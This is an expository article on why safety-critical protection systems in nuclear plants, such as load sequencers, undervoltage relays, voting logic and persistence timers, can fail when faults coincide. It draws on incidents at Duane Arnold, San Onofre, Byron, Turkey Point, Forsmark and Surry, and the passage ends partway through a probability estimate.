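# Testing automatic protection against simultaneous faults in safety-critical control systems

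## The parts of an automatic protection action and the kinds of fault

Automatic protection is equipment that brings a machine or plant to a safer state without waiting for a person to decide. For example, it shuts down a turbine, starts a backup supply or applies a brake when a measurement crosses a limit. Reactors, power grids, ships and automated vehicles rely on it. Each of these steps is a *protection action*, and each occasion that calls for one is a *demand*. Engineers usually design and test protection against one fault at a time. But two or more faults can be present during a real demand, and protection that passed every single-fault test may then do nothing or act too late. Most of the recorded evidence on this problem comes from nuclear and electrical engineering.

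### A pump loses its power

One example is a pump in a nuclear power station that sends cooling water to other machines. It draws current from a 4,160-volt bus, a set of conductors that feeds several large motors and normally takes its power from the grid. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) trains its staff on this type of plant, and its *General Electric Systems Technology Manual* (2011) gives the timing of events when the grid supply fails and nothing else goes wrong.

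A relay detects that the bus voltage has dropped. If the plant's reserve transformer still has grid power, switchgear moves the bus over to it within five cycles of the alternating current, about a twelfth of a second, and the pump never stops. If the reserve transformer has no power either, all three of the plant's emergency diesel generators start once the low voltage has lasted two seconds, and switchgear disconnects nearly every load from the bus while it tries the reserve transformer once more. If the voltage is still missing at five seconds, the breakers that tie the bus to the grid open. The diesel generator needs less than ten seconds to reach its rated speed and voltage. Its breaker then closes, restoring power to the bus, and the pump starts seven seconds later. The pump is stopped for less than twenty seconds in total.

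The diesel engine also depends on this, because the same cooling water carries away its heat. A diesel that starts correctly will still overheat eventually if its cooling water pump does not come back on.

The loads come off the bus first because the engine could not take them all at once. Idaho National Laboratory's *Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability Study* (2003) describes the *load sequencer*, which reconnects large loads to the generator one group at a time. The sequencer is normally a central solid-state unit in plants designed after 1980 and a set of relays and timers spread along the buses in older ones. The loading order depends on plant conditions. If a pipe has also broken and the reactor is losing coolant, the pumps that cool the reactor core start first, at two and seven seconds after the diesel's breaker closes, and the cooling-water pump starts at twelve seconds.

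### What each part takes in and gives out

Most protection actions run through the same parts, in roughly this order.

| Part | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A physical quantity, such as the bus voltage | A signal that follows it |
| Setpoint | The sensor's signal | "Low" or "not low", by comparison with a fixed value |
| Persistence timer | The "low" signal | The same signal, once it has lasted a set time |
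| Voting logic | Signals from several channels | One signal, when enough channels agree |
| Permissive | A request to act, and a condition such as "diesel at rated speed and voltage" | A command, if the condition holds |
| Actuator | The command | A physical step: a breaker closes, a motor turns |
| Power supply | Energy from a battery, the grid or a tank of compressed air | The energy that the other parts run on |

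The setpoint and the timer together determine which conditions trigger the protection. The NRC describes elsewhere undervoltage monitors that switch a safety bus to its onsite supply when the voltage falls to between 50 and 70 percent of its rated value, usually after a delay of half a second to one second. These monitors were designed for a complete loss of grid power, so they don't respond when the voltage drops to 80 percent and stays there, however poorly the motors on the bus are running.

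Voting logic lets a designer choose how many signals must agree before the system acts. In the NRC manual's plant, low voltage on any one of the three emergency buses starts all three diesels, but stopping a diesel requires more agreement. The NRC's *Emergency Diesel Generator Control and Monitoring* (2011) describes a typical circuit in which at least two of three oil pressure switches must agree before the low-pressure signal can shut the engine down.

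The power supply is easy to overlook because it sits beside the chain and not in it. Even an emergency diesel generator depends on other supplies, each of which can fail. It needs battery current to close its breaker and to build up the generator's magnetic field, and the batteries are charged from the same buses that the diesel has to power in an emergency. The engine also needs compressed air to start.

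### Failing to act and acting needlessly

Protection can fail by not acting on a real demand or by acting when there is none. Better sensors sometimes reduce both errors, but with a given set of sensors, most adjustments reduce one and increase the other. For example, lowering the undervoltage setpoint reduces unnecessary starts of the diesel generators but delays the response to some real losses of voltage.

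Delays, permissives and lockouts exist to prevent needless or harmful action. The two-second timer keeps every brief dip in voltage from starting three large engines, and the permissive on each diesel's breaker keeps a half-started diesel from connecting to a bus full of motors waiting to start. The oil-pressure trip is also delayed until seven seconds after the engine has passed 800 revolutions per minute, because an engine that has just begun to turn has not built up its oil pressure, and the trip would otherwise abort every start.

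A *lockout* blocks an action until someone resets it. It often works through a *seal-in*, logic that holds a signal on after its cause has gone. When the diesel's fault circuit triggers a shutdown, the shutdown relay holds itself on through its own contact until a person has cleared the fault and pressed reset. This prevents a damaged engine from restarting automatically, but it also keeps an engine off after an unwarranted shutdown. On 20 March 1990, operators at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had difficulty restarting a diesel after a real loss of bus voltage, and the NRC cited the case in warning other plants about control circuits that lock up.

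Whether these faults stop the engine depends on how badly its power is needed. During a routine test, the control system stops the engine if the cooling water or oil is too hot or the crankcase pressure is too high, since nobody needs the power and a new engine is expensive. In an emergency, "the engine becomes sacrificial," in the training chapter's words, so the control system bypasses most of those trips and only sounds an alarm.

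The two NRC training texts differ on whether a diesel generator should still trip on low oil pressure in an emergency. The plant in the manual ignores low oil pressure and keeps only the trips for overspeed, excess current and an internal generator fault. The chapter on controls also keeps the oil-pressure trip, on the grounds that an engine without oil will soon destroy itself anyway and a redundant diesel is available. This reasoning seems right for a single fault, but it assumes that the other diesel works. If that one has failed too, it might be worth running the engine for the few minutes it has left.

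### The controller and the protection above it

The diesel also shows the difference between protection and ordinary control. A governor continuously meters fuel to the cylinders to keep the engine at the right speed as the load changes. A separate overspeed device does nothing for years, but shuts the engine down if the governor fails and the engine races, regardless of what the governor is doing.

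Large plants use the same arrangement on a larger scale. *Principles relating to the digital instrumentation and control design approach* (2017), from the French nuclear safety institute IRSN, describes two systems for one reactor type: a process automation system that runs the plant in normal conditions, and a protection system that shuts the reactor down and starts the safety equipment. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to Part 50—General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* requires control and protection systems to be separate enough that if any single controller fails, the protection system still meets all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence.

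Automatic protection also takes priority over the human operator, at least at first. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says safety systems should start automatically for any fault that develops in less than about thirty minutes, and should need no human help during that time. Operators may start a safety action, but the design should not let them cancel a correct one.

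A *learned controller* is one whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error. It can replace the governor, with conventional protection above it that overrides it when a limit is crossed. It can also be part of the protection chain itself, for example by combining many sensor readings into the single estimate that is compared with the setpoint. In that position, there may be no further protection to catch its errors.

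### How faults come to coincide

Following the international standards, IRSN defines a *fault* as a defect in a component and a *failure* as the loss of the component's ability to do its job. The distinction matters because a fault can exist in a system for years before any failure follows. Some faults are physical, like a worn relay. Others are in the logic, where every component works but the system responds wrongly in some situation because the designers specified the wrong response or built something other than what they specified. IRSN judges that digital equipment raises the share of logic faults relative to physical ones.

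*Coincident faults* are two or more faults present during the same demand, though they often begin at different times. They can arise in four ways.

A *latent fault* stays hidden until a test or a demand reveals it. Such faults tend to occur in standby equipment, which is idle most of the time, because a broken part looks the same as a working one when neither is running. *Near Miss at Calvert Cliffs*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that two emergency diesel systems at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland failed for different reasons during the same event, although both had recently been tested.

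In a *common-cause failure*, several redundant parts fail from one shared cause. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009) divides this into a fault that exists in every copy and an event that triggers it in all of them. It counts the failures as concurrent when the time between them is too short to repair or recover the equipment. Software is an obvious concern because identical programs contain identical mistakes, and redundant channels that receive the same signals will make those mistakes at the same time. Hardware can also fail this way. The NRC has pointed out that a loss of grid power, which makes both of a plant's diesel generators pick up their emergency load, could trip them both.

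A *consequential fault* follows from an earlier fault or from the protection's response to it. For instance, when protection shuts down a reactor, the grid loses that plant's output and may sag or collapse. If that happens, the plant's safety equipment loses the grid supply it was about to use.

Equipment out of service for maintenance is the easiest of the four to understand, and it need not be broken. The diesel's local control switch has a maintenance position in which even an emergency start signal will not turn the engine, so that a mechanic can work on it safely.

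### The single-failure criterion

The nuclear industry's standard rule for handling faults is the *single-failure criterion*, which requires the safety function to survive any one failure. In the plant with the pump, any two of the three electrical divisions can bring the reactor to a safe shutdown after a loss of coolant, so losing one division for any reason still leaves enough.

Basic and Vrbanic (2015), in *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion*, compared national versions of the criterion for the Canadian regulator. By their account, the single failure includes all the consequential faults that follow from it, and the analysis must also assume any latent fault that designers can identify but no test can detect, along with any failures and needless actions caused by the accident itself. The IAEA's version also counts a needless action as a type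 of failure.

The analysis still leaves out a good deal. It excludes two independent faults by definition. It also seems to exclude latent faults that a test *could* detect, since it adds only the undetectable ones and in effect assumes that the rest have already been found and repaired. It therefore depends heavily on the tests.

The American rules only partly cover failures with a common cause. They treat several failures from a single occurrence as one failure, which in principle covers a fire or a flood. But the text in force in August 2026 lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters for which specific requirements are not yet suitably defined, though applicants must still consider them. This wording may change. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC proposed in July 2026 to rewrite large parts of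 its reactor regulations, including Part 50, and hopes to have a final rule before the commission around the turn of the year.

Maintenance uses up the margin that the criterion provides. If one of the three divisions is out for repair and a second fails on demand, only one is left, where the design calls for two. Regulators permit this for limited periods. Under the IAEA guidance that Basic and Vrbanic review, the permitted time depends on how much redundancy remains, how reliable the equipment is and how much the risk rises in the meantime. This is sensible, because otherwise equipment would go unrepaired until the next shutdown, but the plant might not meet the criterion during the repair.

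The standard IEEE 603, as worded in IEEE's *Correction Sheet* (1995), also allows designers to use a probabilistic assessment to exclude failures that are not credible from the analysis. Whether a combination of faults is credible is often disputed.

Finally, the criterion concerns the number of failures and has little to do with when they happen, or with whether one fault leaves the logic in a state that blocks the response to another. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-17, Revision 1* describes a flaw in how the diesel generators at the Surry plant in Virginia took on load, which the plant's owner reported in May 1989. The generators could have been overloaded if grid power had failed after an accident signal had already started the safety equipment. The designers had not considered events in that order, and the overload could have occurred without any component breaking.

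## How a second fault blocks an automatic action

The flaw at Surry was in the logic. At least five other plants have had logic that blocked, or would have blocked, a protection action when a second fault was present. Tests exposed the flaws at San Onofre and Turkey Point, and real events exposed those at Byron and Forsmark. At Duane Arnold, the training staff worked out the problem from the design before any test or accident revealed it.

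### A signal that stands in for the real condition

A load sequencer is useful when a diesel generator supplies the safety buses. When the grid supplies them, the sequencer only causes delay, because the grid can start all the emergency pumps at once. The designers of the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa therefore gave the sequencers a permissive that let them act only if grid power was unavailable.

The logic checked for grid power at two transformers upstream of the safety buses, called the startup and standby transformers, rather than at the buses themselves. It treated the grid as available if either transformer was live. In October 1984 the plant lost a third transformer in a fire, and then ran its ordinary loads on the startup transformer and its safety loads on the standby transformer. If the standby transformer failed in that arrangement, the safety buses would go dead while the logic still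 indicated that grid power was available.

According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 85-91* (1985), the training staff realised in August 1985 that an accident signal at that moment would make the logic bypass the sequencers. Every emergency load would then go onto the diesel generators in a single block, and the plant would probably lose both generators.

| Accident signal | Standby transformer | Startup transformer | Logic indicates grid power | Result |
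|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Live | Live | Yes, correctly | All emergency pumps start at once on the grid, which can carry them |
| No | Lost | Live | Yes, wrongly | The diesels supply the buses, and the emergency pumps have no signal to start |
| Yes | Lost | Live | Yes, wrongly | All emergency pumps start at once on the diesels, which probably fail |
| Yes | Lost | Lost | No, correctly | The sequencers start the pumps on the diesels one group at a time |

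The last row is odd because the plant is better off losing both transformers during an accident than losing only one. A test that combined an accident signal with a complete loss of grid power would therefore have passed.

The dangerous pair was an accident plus one failed transformer, a combination that the single-failure criterion requires a plant to survive. The NRC judged the design incompatible with its rule on electric power systems. The flaw had been there since the plant was built, and the owner missed it again when it reviewed the design after the fire.

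As a temporary repair, the owner set certain sequencer test switches to their test position, which forced the sequencers to work regardless of what the logic indicated about the grid. This presumably meant the pumps would start more slowly in an accident with healthy grid power. The owner was also developing a permanent change for the NRC to review. Since the problem came from measuring voltage upstream, the obvious fix is to measure it at the safety buses.

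### A reset that removes later protection

After a pipe break, an automatic signal starts *safety injection*, in which pumps force cooling water into the reactor. Once the pumps are running, operators must be able to stop or adjust them one by one without the signal restarting them. The accident procedure at San Onofre 1 in California therefore required them to block the signal.

The operators' blocking of the signal was a problem only because the diesel sequencing circuit depended on it as well as the pumps. If the grid then failed, nothing would automatically reconnect the injection pumps to the buses that the diesels supplied. The reactor would still be losing coolant, and the pumps would stay off until someone noticed and restarted them. The owner found the problem during testing in 1980.

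This can happen without anyone making a mistake. The operators follow the procedure, the diesels start, and the circuit works as designed. But the same signal both starts the pumps and records that an accident is in progress, so when the operators reset it after the pumps have started, they also erase the record.

The NRC's staff already knew about this kind of flaw. They had discussed it in a November 1976 report as one of fifteen technical issues, and they considered it resolved at every operating plant. According to the NRC's *Issue 26*, San Onofre led them to believe there was a deficiency in the process. They then moved the matter into a wider issue about losing grid power after a loss of coolant, where the delay between the two events also matters.

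Two repairs are plausible. Designers can add a separate memory of the accident that the operators' block does not clear, or the procedure can include a step for operators to restart the pumps by hand if the grid fails. The memory keeps the action automatic, but it is another seal-in, and someone has to decide when it is safe to clear it.

### Voting logic that misses a broken phase

Large motors draw current from three conductors, called phases A, B and C. If one breaks, a running motor may keep turning, but it draws more current through the other two and can overheat.

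Each of the two safety buses at Unit 2 of the Byron plant in Illinois had two undervoltage relays. One measured the voltage between phases A and B, and the other between B and C. Both relays had to read low before the protection would disconnect the bus from the grid and start its diesel generator. Requiring both prevents one faulty relay from cutting off a healthy supply, and both relays read low in a complete loss of grid power.

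A single broken phase affects both relays only if it is phase B, which both measure against. If A or C breaks, one relay still reads a normal voltage and the vote fails. Four days after the event at Unit 2, Byron and its sister plant Braidwood notified the NRC of this weakness.

On 30 January 2012 an insulator broke in the switchyard, and the phase C conductor came away from the line that supplied Unit 2's safety buses. A different undervoltage scheme, on the four pumps that circulate water through the reactor, detected the fault and shut the reactor down. That scheme needed only one of two phase readings to be low on two of the pumps. The buses for the other two pumps then switched to the damaged supply, as designed, and all four pumps tripped on excess current (NRC, 2012, Bulletin 2012-01).

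Meanwhile the safety buses stayed connected to the broken supply. Several safety motors tripped on overload, including pumps for service water and for adding water to the reactor, but no diesel started. About eight minutes after the shutdown, an operator switched a voltmeter from the A–B reading, which was normal, to the other two pairs and saw that a phase was missing. The operators then opened the breakers to the grid supply, which removed all voltage from the safety buses. The relays could detect this total loss, so the diesels started automatically and restored power.

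The event at Byron involved only one physical failure. A conductor broke and also caused a fault to earth, but the owner's later analysis for the NRC attributes both to the same insulator. The second fault was a latent one in the voting logic. The second safety bus didn't help because both buses used the same logic and drew power from the same damaged line.

NRC staff later said that they had not specifically considered a single open phase when licensing the operating plants, because they did not know of the weakness until Byron. Other engineers had considered it by 1986, when an IEEE standard called for bus voltage schemes to monitor all three phases and to keep working correctly if one was lost. The NRC had not endorsed that guidance. Beaver Valley 1, FitzPatrick and Nine Mile Point 1 had also each gone several weeks with an open phase in a grid supply. Routine checks did not detect the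 fault, and there were no other signs of it because the supplies were not carrying the plants' loads at the time.

In a presentation on the problem, NRC staff listed every operating American plant except Seabrook as susceptible. On 28 February 2012, Byron Unit 1 lost its normal grid supply too. In its report to the NRC, the owner attributed both events to a failed switchyard insulator.

Adding a third relay between C and A, with a two-out-of-three vote, would not be a general solution, although it would apparently have caught the fault at Byron. The NRC staff concluded that schemes based on the size of the voltage cannot identify an open phase. One reason is that some transformers partly recreate the missing phase on their output side. Byron's owner, Exelon, instead developed a scheme of programmed microprocessor relays for its nuclear plants, with separate logic for detecting an open phase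 and for avoiding needless trips. The NRC (2023) closed the bulletin in March 2023, eleven years after the event.

### A self-test that blocks a real demand

In 1991, Florida Power & Light accepted four new programmable load sequencers for service at its Turkey Point plant in Florida, two for each of the plant's two reactors. The sequencers could test themselves continuously. In automatic mode, each one simulated a series of events about an hour apart, such as a pipe break with loss of grid power, and began the series again after sixteen hours. During a test, an inhibit signal kept the sequencer from starting real equipment. If a real signal arrived, the test was supposed to stop and the inhibit signal was supposed to clear.

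In five of the sixteen hours, the inhibit did not clear. The owner, in the NRC's *Part 21 Report* (1995), traces this to a software latch that the simulated signal set and a real safety injection signal could then hold. If the real signal arrived fifteen seconds or more into one of those five tests, the test stopped as intended, but the inhibit stayed on because the real signal was holding the latch.

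The owner calculated that a sequencer had a 25 percent chance of failing to respond to an accident signal from its own half of the safety equipment, and about a 6 percent chance for a signal from the other reactor. All four sequencers had the same software, so overlapping test cycles could block all of them at once.

Staff found the defect during an integrated test on 3 November 1994. While Unit 4 was shut down for refuelling, they sent a safety injection signal through its whole protection system. The signal should also have started pumps at Unit 3, which was running at full power, but one of Unit 3's sequencers did not respond.

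The same fault had appeared earlier that year, when one pump failed to start during a needless actuation at Unit 3. The staff could not reproduce the failure and considered it intermittent. Once they understood the latch, they could reproduce it at will on a simulator. It had seemed intermittent only because it depended on which test the sequencer was running.

The logic designer and the independent verifier had both overlooked how the test logic interacted with the real inhibits. The acceptance tests missed the defect because they did not include a real signal during every simulated event. The defect also had no effect when the grid failed as well as the pipe. As at Duane Arnold, the logic handled the more severe combination correctly but failed on the milder one.

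The plant had already been notified of a sequencer self-test problem at another plant, but NRC inspectors found that its response had been "narrow in scope". They classified the inadequate design, review and testing of the 1991 sequencer change as an apparent violation, though they praised the owner's response after November 1994.

Florida Power & Light estimated that the defect raised the yearly chance of core damage by about 3 percent, and judged this insignificant. Most of the affected accidents left operators at least ten minutes to start the pumps by hand. A large pipe break, the worst case, left about four. The company had six crews rehearse accidents with failed sequencers on a simulator, and with grid power available the slowest crew took three minutes and fifteen seconds to start everything. In ordinary training that summer, crews had taken four to five minutes to line up all the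 equipment after a complete sequencer failure, although the injection pumps come early in that procedure. The margin looks thin, and it depends on operators acting within a few minutes, whereas under ONR's guidance they would have about thirty.

The immediate fix was to switch off the self-test. This removed the block, but the self-test had been meant to catch broken parts between monthly manual tests. In its place, staff inspected the sequencers' indicator lights every eight hours, and they resumed the monthly tests in January 1995. The owner planned to correct the software at each reactor's next refuelling.

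Testing can also trigger protection unnecessarily. The NRC's *Multiple Equipment Failures in Safety-Related Systems (Generic Letter 79-24)* (1979) describes a monthly test of train A, one of two safety trains at a pressurised-water reactor. The operator correctly entered a signal for high steam flow but also entered one for low steam pressure by mistake. Together, the signals indicated a broken steam pipe, so the protection system shut down the reactor and signalled the main steam valves to close. One valve stayed open because of a faulty solenoid, which created a pressure difference between two steam lines. Train B, which was not in test, responded by starting safety injection. A second solenoid then failed on a feedwater valve, and a backup feedwater pump tripped on overspeed.

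This event involved a needless action, not a blocked one, but it shows how far the effects of a fault can spread when half of the protection is in test. It also revealed two latent solenoid faults that might have shared a cause. The NRC asked all owners of pressurised-water reactors to review their test procedures and look for combinations of failures they had not analysed.

Turkey Point's engineers found another error in June 1995 while preparing the corrected software. If grid power failed and an accident signal followed within a particular half-second window, the sequencer would send certain breakers open and close orders at the same time. Each breaker had an *anti-pumping* circuit, which prevents damage from rapid opening and closing. When the two orders arrive together, the circuit blocks the close order, and the breaker can't close until both orders end and a new close order arrives.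 The sequencer would never send that new order, so the breakers would stay open, and Unit 4's diesels would lose their cooling fans and overheat after about fourteen minutes.

### Equipment protection that disconnects the safety supply

The Forsmark 1 reactor in Sweden lost half of its emergency power on 25 July 2006 because of this conflict between protecting a device and keeping a safety system supplied. The plant has four emergency power trains, A to D, and any two are enough. Each has a diesel generator and an *uninterruptible power supply* (UPS) for instruments and controls. In the UPS, a rectifier turns alternating current from the plant into direct current to charge a battery, and an inverter turns the battery's current back into alternating current. If the plant's supply fails, the battery feeds the inverter without interruption.

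KSU (2007), the Swedish nuclear industry's training company, published a timeline of the event:

1. At 13:20 a switching error in the 400-kilovolt switchyard outside the plant caused an arc that short-circuited two phases. The grid company had misjudged the need for an interlock, so the switchyard's protection did not clear the fault in its normal tenth of a second.
2. Forsmark 1 disconnected from the grid. Its generators had been raising their output to make up for the drop in voltage, and with the grid gone the voltage inside the plant overshot to about 120 percent of normal.
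3. Within two seconds the rectifiers and inverters in trains A and B tripped. Their instruments and controls lost power.
4. The turbines slowed, and the frequency of the plant's own supply fell with them. Relays should have opened the generator breakers and switched the plant to a separate 70-kilovolt line. They acted wrongly because the phases were connected in the wrong order, an error that tests had missed after the relays were replaced in 2005.
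5. Between 24 and 37 seconds, the safety buses disconnected from the failing supply. All four diesels started. Those in trains C and D connected to their buses, but those in A and B could not.
6. After 22 minutes, the operators restored power to the A and B buses by hand.

The diesels in trains A and B were running, but the equipment that measured their speed drew its power from the UPS in the same train. The inverters had disconnected the batteries, which had not failed, from their loads, so the speed equipment had no power. The control system therefore could not confirm that the engines were up to speed, and the permissive for closing their breakers was never met.

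If the rectifier trips before the inverter, it isolates the UPS from the surge and the battery takes over. The European Nuclear Society reports that the inverter's protection acted first in two of the four units. *Defence in Depth of Electrical Systems and Grid Interaction* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2009) therefore recommends that plants coordinate their protection settings so that the incoming supply always trips before the devices running on the battery.

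Trains C and D had the same design, and there is no firm explanation for their survival. The Nuclear Energy Agency attributes it to "pure chance", meaning small variations in the protective settings. KSU thinks small differences in the circuits probably weakened the surge in those trains. Duchac and Noël (2011), in *Disturbances in the European Nuclear Power Plant Safety Related Electrical Systems*, consider the reason unknown. Neither proposed cause is a designed defence, so the number of trains lost could easily have been different.

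Each channel of the reactor's shutdown logic, by contrast, votes for a shutdown when it loses power, so the interruptions in trains A and B produced the two votes needed for a full shutdown. In the pressure relief system, the same principle meant that the loss of two channels partly triggered an unneeded release of steam. Designers therefore have to decide for each function what a loss of power should do, and they have to consider the loss of more than one train.

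Two trains kept the core cooled, and the water level stayed at least 1.9 metres above it. If all four buses had lost power, operators could still have restored it by hand from the plant's normal distribution system, in good time to prevent core damage. The plant's owner and the Swedish regulator judged that a core meltdown would have been very probable only if all four buses had stayed without power for eight hours. But the four trains were supposed to be independent, and one external disturbance disabled two of them.

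The UPS trips were meant to prevent damage to the rectifiers and inverters. Designers bypass most of a diesel's trips in an emergency, but bypassing the inverter's trip might have been worse, since a severe surge could destroy the inverter and leave the train without instrument power for much longer than 22 minutes. Making the rectifier trip first protects both the inverter and the instrument power supply.

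The regulator required the owner to make the battery-backed network more resistant to voltage surges before restarting, according to a notice from Nord Pool (2006), the Nordic electricity exchange. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Forsmark also planned to correct the frequency relays and add a parallel supply for the diesels' speed measurement. Another plant of very similar design had already removed the diesels' dependence on the UPS, but Duchac and Noël think Forsmark's staff probably did not know this.

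The size of the surge that the repaired equipment should withstand is harder to determine. After the event, the UPS supplier confirmed that the overvoltage protection worked as expected between 85 and 110 percent of normal voltage, but the surge had gone well above that range. The standards that the Nuclear Energy Agency reviewed commonly assumed a maximum of 120 percent, yet the Olkiluoto 1 reactor in Finland had a surge of 150 percent in May 2008. As an interim measure, the plant changed its protection to disconnect the generator when the voltage stays above 115 percent for six seconds. This should limit a long surge, but the inverters at Forsmark had tripped within two seconds.

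## How time delays and fault order defeat an automatic action

At Turkey Point, the breakers would have stayed open only if the accident signal had arrived within a particular half-second. In more ordinary cases, a delay that suits one fault may be wrong for two, or a second fault may occur while the equipment is still responding to the first.

### The window for a persistence timer

A persistence timer has to run for longer than any disturbance it should ignore. It also has to finish early enough for the equipment to start before any harm is done. Let H be the length of the longest harmless disturbance, A the time between the start of the dangerous condition and the moment when the equipment must be working, and E the time the equipment needs to start. The timer setting T must then satisfy:

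H < T < A − E

A workable setting exists only if H + E is less than A.

Suppose that ordinary voltage dips last up to 2 seconds, that pumps must deliver water within 30 seconds, and that a diesel generator and its pumps need 20 seconds to start. Any timer setting between 2 and 10 seconds works. Now suppose the grid is also weak, so that the voltage takes 12 seconds to recover after large motors start. No setting works, because the timer must run for more than 12 seconds to ignore the recovery and less than 10 to meet the deadline. A slow diesel can also leave no workable setting. If the diesel and pumps need 29 seconds to start, the timer must finish within 1 second, and ordinary dips longer than that will set it off.

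A loss of coolant can narrow the range of workable time delays at both ends. It sets a deadline for getting water to the reactor core, which limits how long the delay can be. It also starts large motors that pull the voltage down, and the delay must be long enough to outlast that dip.

When no delay setting works, the designer has to change something other than the timer. The equipment could start faster, the supply could be stronger, or the system could use more information to apply different delays in different conditions. The Surry plant used different delays, according to *Evaluation of LOCA With Delayed Loop and Loop With Delayed LOCA Accident* (Martinez-Guridi, Samanta and colleagues, 1997), a Brookhaven National Laboratory study for the NRC. (LOCA stands for loss-of-coolant accident, and LOOP for loss of offsite power, meaning power from the grid.) If the bus voltage fell below 75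 percent, the bus switched to its diesel after 2 seconds. If the voltage was between 75 and 90 percent and there was an accident signal, the bus switched after 7 seconds.

A persistence timer normally resets to zero when the reading recovers. A fault that comes and goes, or a controller that makes the reading oscillate, can therefore keep the timer from finishing.

### A pipe break, then a loss of grid power

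Surry's designers planned for a pipe break and a loss of grid power at the same instant. In that case, no emergency pump is running when the diesel generator takes over, and the sequencer can start the pumps one group at a time. If the grid fails half a minute after the pipe breaks, the pumps are already running.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Each of three groups of pumps draws 1.5 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a measure of electrical load) when running and 5 MVA while starting. If the groups start in turn, the load peaks at 5 MVA, then 6.5 (one group running and one starting), then 8 (two running and one starting). If they all start together, the load reaches 15 MVA. The diesel generator can carry 9 MVA for a few seconds.

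| Seconds after the break | Plant that sheds loads and resets its sequencer | Plant that does neither |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An accident signal shuts down the reactor and starts the diesel. The grid still supplies the bus. | The same |
| 2, 7 and 12 | The sequencer starts the three groups on grid power. | The same |
| 10 | The diesel reaches full speed and runs without a load. | The same |
| 30 | Grid power fails and the pumps slow down. | The same |
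| 32 | The undervoltage timer finishes. The bus disconnects from the grid, and all three groups disconnect from the bus. | The bus disconnects from the grid, and the diesel's breaker closes onto all three groups. The load approaches 15 MVA and the diesel trips. |
| 35 | The diesel's breaker closes onto an empty bus. | No power |
| 37 | Group 1 starts, at 5 MVA. | No power |
| 42 | Group 2 starts, at 6.5 MVA. | No power |
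| 47 | Group 3 starts, at 8 MVA. | No power |
| 52 | All three groups are running, at 4.5 MVA. | No power |

The 15 MVA is an upper limit, because motors that are still turning draw less than motors starting from rest. But the diesel could not carry even 10 MVA.

If the grid had failed at the same time as the pipe, both plants would have started the three groups at 12, 17 and 22 seconds without trouble. A test of simultaneous faults therefore cannot show the difference between the two designs. The result also depends on how long after the pipe the grid fails. If it fails at 9 seconds, two groups are already running, and the load on the second plant's diesel could reach 10 MVA.

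### What has to happen before the pumps restart

*Load shedding* means disconnecting running loads from a bus. Surry's original logic did not shed emergency loads that had already started on grid power, because shedding would not be needed if an accident and a power loss happened at the same time. The owner's analysis showed that the diesel generator would overload and trip if grid power was lost after those loads had started. Surry then changed the loading so that the diesel picked up a few small but critical loads together and the rest in turn.

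The pause between 32 and 35 seconds in the example protects the motors. A motor that loses its supply keeps turning and briefly acts as a generator, which leaves a *residual voltage* on the bus. If the diesel connects while this voltage is high and out of step with the diesel's own, the sudden current and torque can damage the motor. Plants that account for this keep the diesel disconnected until the residual voltage falls below about 25 percent of normal. A plant designed only for simultaneous faults may have no such pause, presumably because the voltage would decay anyway while the diesel started.

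Martinez-Guridi and colleagues estimated a 27 percent chance of permanent damage to a pump motor if a plant neither shed its loads nor paused. They did not expect damage to the diesel generator. As an alternative to pausing, they describe a device that compares the two voltages, makes the connection when they are nearly in step, and can transfer the motors within about a sixth of a second.

The sequencer's timers must also reset. If the grid fails partway through the first sequence and the timers do not reset, the sequencer can lock up and start nothing more. Some plants reset the timers automatically, while others leave it to an operator. At San Onofre, by contrast, a reset by the operators removed the signal that the pumps needed.

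Each pump's breaker also needs time between an open order and the next close order. The anti-pumping circuit that could have blocked the breakers at Turkey Point can also block them when the two orders don't overlap but come too close together. The Brookhaven team found that a close order could lock a breaker open if it arrived within about two to six seconds of a trip. In the plants they reviewed, the close order came three to ten seconds after the loss of power. In the timeline above, the gap is five seconds, so a breaker that needed six would stay open. Redundant pumps usually have identical timing, so both could lock out together.

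In this case a longer delay is safer, up to a point. The team modelled plants that start all their emergency pumps at once on grid power, but disconnect them and restart them in turn when switching to the diesel generator. Waiting ten seconds instead of three before reconnecting the pumps to the diesel generator cut the estimated risk by about two-thirds, but the extra seconds use up some of the time available to cool the core.

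The pumps in the timeline start, stop and start again. Engineers call this *double sequencing*, and it can happen without a complete loss of grid power. In January 1995 the Palo Verde plant in Arizona reported that starting its emergency pumps could pull the bus voltage below 90 percent. If the voltage stayed there for about 35 seconds, relays would disconnect the grid, stop the pumps and restart them on diesel power. Water would then begin to reach the reactor more than half a minute after the accident signal.

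The second start can also be harder on the equipment. Motors that have been operating at low voltage are already hot. Pipes may have partly drained while the pumps were off, and the returning water can hit hard enough to damage them, an effect called *water hammer*.

The faults can also come in the opposite order. A loss of grid power can raise the reactor's pressure until a relief valve opens, and if the valve then sticks open, the reactor loses coolant through it. By then the diesel is already carrying the ordinary shutdown loads. Adding the accident loads may overload it, or the two loading sequences may overlap and stall the engine. In some designs, the logic does not add the accident loads if the diesel is already supplying the bus.

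The timing differs between the two main types of American reactor. In boiling-water reactors, which make steam inside the reactor vessel, the valves can open within seconds, while the first loading sequence is still running. In pressurised-water reactors, which make steam in a separate circuit, the loss of coolant would probably come after the first sequence had finished. The Brookhaven team found 120 losses of grid power between 1984 and 1993, and a valve opened after eight of them. They concluded that existing risk studies overestimated how often a valve would stick open after a power loss. But those studies left out diesel overload and sequencing faults, and the team expected that including them would raise the estimated risk.

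### Whether the second fault is a coincidence

The NRC had already dismissed one version of the problem as too unlikely to matter. In *Issue 17*, its staff considered a loss of coolant followed by an unrelated loss of grid power, after operators had reset the safety injection signal. They put the chance of a serious pipe break at 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year and the chance of a random power loss in the critical first hour at 2 in 100,000. They assumed that an improper reset would disable the diesels one time in ten. Multiplying these gives 2 × 10⁻⁹ per reactor-year, or once in 500 million reactor-years.

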